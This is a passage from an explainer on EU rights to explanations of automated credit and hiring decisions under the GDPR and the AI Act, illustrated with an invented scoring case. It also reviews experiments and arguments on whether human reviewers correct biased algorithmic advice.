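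A company cannot refuse to answer an applicant just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that this conflicts with the GDPR because each case needs its own assessment. The procedure also lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the real method, but only when the company claims secrecy.

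The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Its interpretation binds other EU courts that face the same question. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough. Companies would have to address the individual's case or risk fines.

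### Three explanations of one refusal

An invented example shows why the type of explanation matters. Suppose a credit agency awards points, and a phone company refuses anybody with fewer than 60. Eva has lived at her address for two years, in a district where many people fail to pay their bills. The agency has also recorded the previous tenant's unpaid bill as hers.

| | Points available | Eva's points |
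|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 40 | 40 |
| Time at current address | 4 per year, up to 20 | 8 |
| No unpaid bills | 15 | 0 |
| District with few unpaid bills | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 48 |

A feature attribution would compare Eva with a reference applicant. If that applicant has lived at the same address for four years, has no unpaid bills and comes from a good district, they score 81. The attribution divides the 33-point difference between their score and Eva's into 15 points for her unpaid bill, 10 for her district and 8 for the time at her address.

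This would lead Eva to the bill, which is first on the list. But the rest of the list is a poor guide to what would get her the contract. The district ranks above the address, yet a better district would raise her score only to 58. Three more years at the same address would raise it to 60, which is just enough.

In a counterfactual explanation, the agency would tell Eva that without the unpaid bill she would have had 63 points and received the contract. This is hard to improve on for contesting the refusal, because it identifies the incorrect fact and shows that correcting it would reverse the decision. However, the agency could just as truthfully tell her that she would have received the contract if she had lived at her address for five years. Eva might then wait three years without learning about the bill. To be helpful, an agency should therefore report the effect of changing each factor,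 including changes that would not have been enough to reverse the decision.

A rule trace would show the whole calculation: 40 points to start with, 8 for two years at her address, nothing for bills or district, and a refusal because 48 is less than 60. For a score this simple, it may be the best single explanation. It would probably satisfy the Court if the agency put it in plain language, since the Court objected to complex formulas and exhaustive detail. For a neural network, the equivalent record would be an enormous list of multiplications.

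The trace also shows Eva that the agency takes her district into account, which she would not learn from a counterfactual about the bill. She may want to argue that her neighbours' debts should not affect her. But the trace doesn't give the agency's reason for including the district, just as MYCIN could not explain why young children should not have tetracycline.

Even facts that nobody can change belong in the explanation. The expert's list of data in CK's case included her date of birth and sex. Telling a woman that a man with the same record would have received the contract doesn't help her qualify for one, but it could be the basis of a discrimination complaint.

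All three explanations are useful to Eva only if they correctly describe how her score was calculated. An attribution that a separate program estimates afterwards may be wrong, as the misleading explanations of the bail model showed. Eva can check because the GDPR entitles her to have wrong data corrected. She can make the agency delete the bill and then ask for a new score. If everything else is the same and her score stays at 48, the explanation was wrong.

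### When a person signs the refusal

Article 22 applies to decisions that software makes alone. A bank might therefore have an employee approve each refusal and argue that the article no longer applies. To close this loophole, guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision, but an applicant can rarely tell whether the employee has them.

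The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these cases. According to *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision seriously affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These include many systems that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an employee made the final decision.

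The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it is likely to have limited practical effect for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), is more hopeful, but insists that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision. The article requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but does not mention challenging decisions. A bank could tell Eva that software had scored her and that the main elements were her payment record and address. That might satisfy the article, but she would not know that one bill had decided the outcome.

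The Act also sets rules for human oversight of the software. Under *Article 14*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, companies must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. *Article 26*, also from the AI Act Service Desk, requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

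These oversight duties were due to apply to credit scoring and hiring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force less than a week before that date postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that make and use them. For credit scoring, hiring and other listed uses, the new date is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

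| Law | Duty | Applies to credit scoring from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Explain how an automated decision used the person's data | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allow human intervention and let the person contest the decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Appoint overseers with competence and authority | 2 December 2027 |
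| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

The last date is unclear because the amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

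Systems already in use by the new date are exempt from most of the Act until their design changes significantly. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the new duties. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

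The GDPR rights remain in force during the delay, so CK could still demand an explanation. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case.

### Do reviewers correct unfair advice?

Both laws assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. The European Commission's research centre tested this assumption in an experiment with 1,411 professionals from banks and human resources departments in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either biased or designed to be fair. The researchers also held interviews and workshops.

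The participants were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, which suggests they were not good at filtering out discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it. The improvement therefore came from changing the software, and the participants' own biases still affected the outcome.

The centre's summaries of the experiment emphasise different findings. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, first reported that reviewers had "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that reviewers were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems and warned that human oversight could perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because someone who ignores most advice will ignore good and bad advice alike. But they suggest different problems. Reviewers who trust the software too much may approve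 its unfair refusals, while reviewers who ignore it may replace a fair recommendation with a prejudiced decision.

In the interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. A better explanation may not help much if a reviewer notices the unfairness but does not think correcting it is part of the job. The experiment did not test this, because it compared fair and biased recommendations, not different explanations.

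Reviewers in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely than those in the European study. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not recruitment professionals, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Their ability to choose evenly without biased advice did not lead them to notice or resist the bias.

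Accurate advice can also change what reviewers are trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about either government loans or releasing defendants before trial. In the loan decisions, seeing a computer's estimate of the risk made people more reluctant to take risks, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A government loan programme may exist to help people whom banks consider risky, so a reviewer could predict repayment more accurately and still serve the programme's purpose less well.

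None of these experiments involved real applicants. Real reviewers might take more care because somebody's loan or job is at stake, or less because they have many files to get through and seldom learn which refusals were mistakes.

### Green's objection and the reply

Green took the argument further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Many of them let governments use algorithms for sensitive decisions provided a person oversees the result. Green objects that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do this reliably, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that an official has the final say, and when something goes wrong it can blame that official instead of the people who bought or built the system.

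If Green is right, a rule that requires ineffective oversight may be worse than no rule. Without the reassurance of a human reviewer, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up. This is harder to show than the first objection, because it depends on what governments would otherwise have done. Some might have used the same algorithm with no reviewer. Green was also writing about public agencies, which answer to voters, unlike a phone company.

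Defenders of human review reply that most reviewers have never had a fair chance, and that reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, time to study the case, and information beyond the score. The Berlin research institute HIIG, which studied lending as part of a project on human oversight, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Article 26 requires that reviewers have authority, training and support, but it doesn't mention time.

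Eva's case shows why the reply is at least partly right. A phone company employee who sees only "48" has no grounds to disagree with it, but could correct the mistake in minutes after seeing the unpaid bill and Eva's proof that it belongs to somebody else. The software never had that proof. In the experiments, by contrast, reviewers had to find the fault in the advice without hearing from the applicant.

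Reviewers also need enough time for each refusal. Suppose one employee has a 35-hour week to review 1,000 refusals. That leaves about two minutes for each. Reviewing only the 100 that applicants contest would leave 21 minutes for each. But many people with good grounds to contest a refusal will not do so, often because nobody has told them what it was based on. An explanation like the counterfactual about Eva's bill could therefore make review more effective by helping those people to ask for it.

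It is harder to give a reviewer authority over a decision that two companies share. Only the phone company can give Eva a contract, and only the agency can delete the bill from its records. A reviewer at either company could sincerely tell her that they have no power to fix the problem.

Even a reviewer with all three advantages would usually correct only one decision. Eva would get her phone, but the next applicant from her district would still lose ten points. This supports Green's second objection, because a good appeals process can make a questionable rule look fair. Only someone with power over the system, such as the agency's management, a regulator or a court, can change the rule.

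Green would put most of the burden on the agency before anyone uses the algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit both to public review. The AI Act is less strict, because Article 14 requires that people can override a system but sets no minimum for how many of its errors they must catch. A lender could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known mistakes in their normal work.
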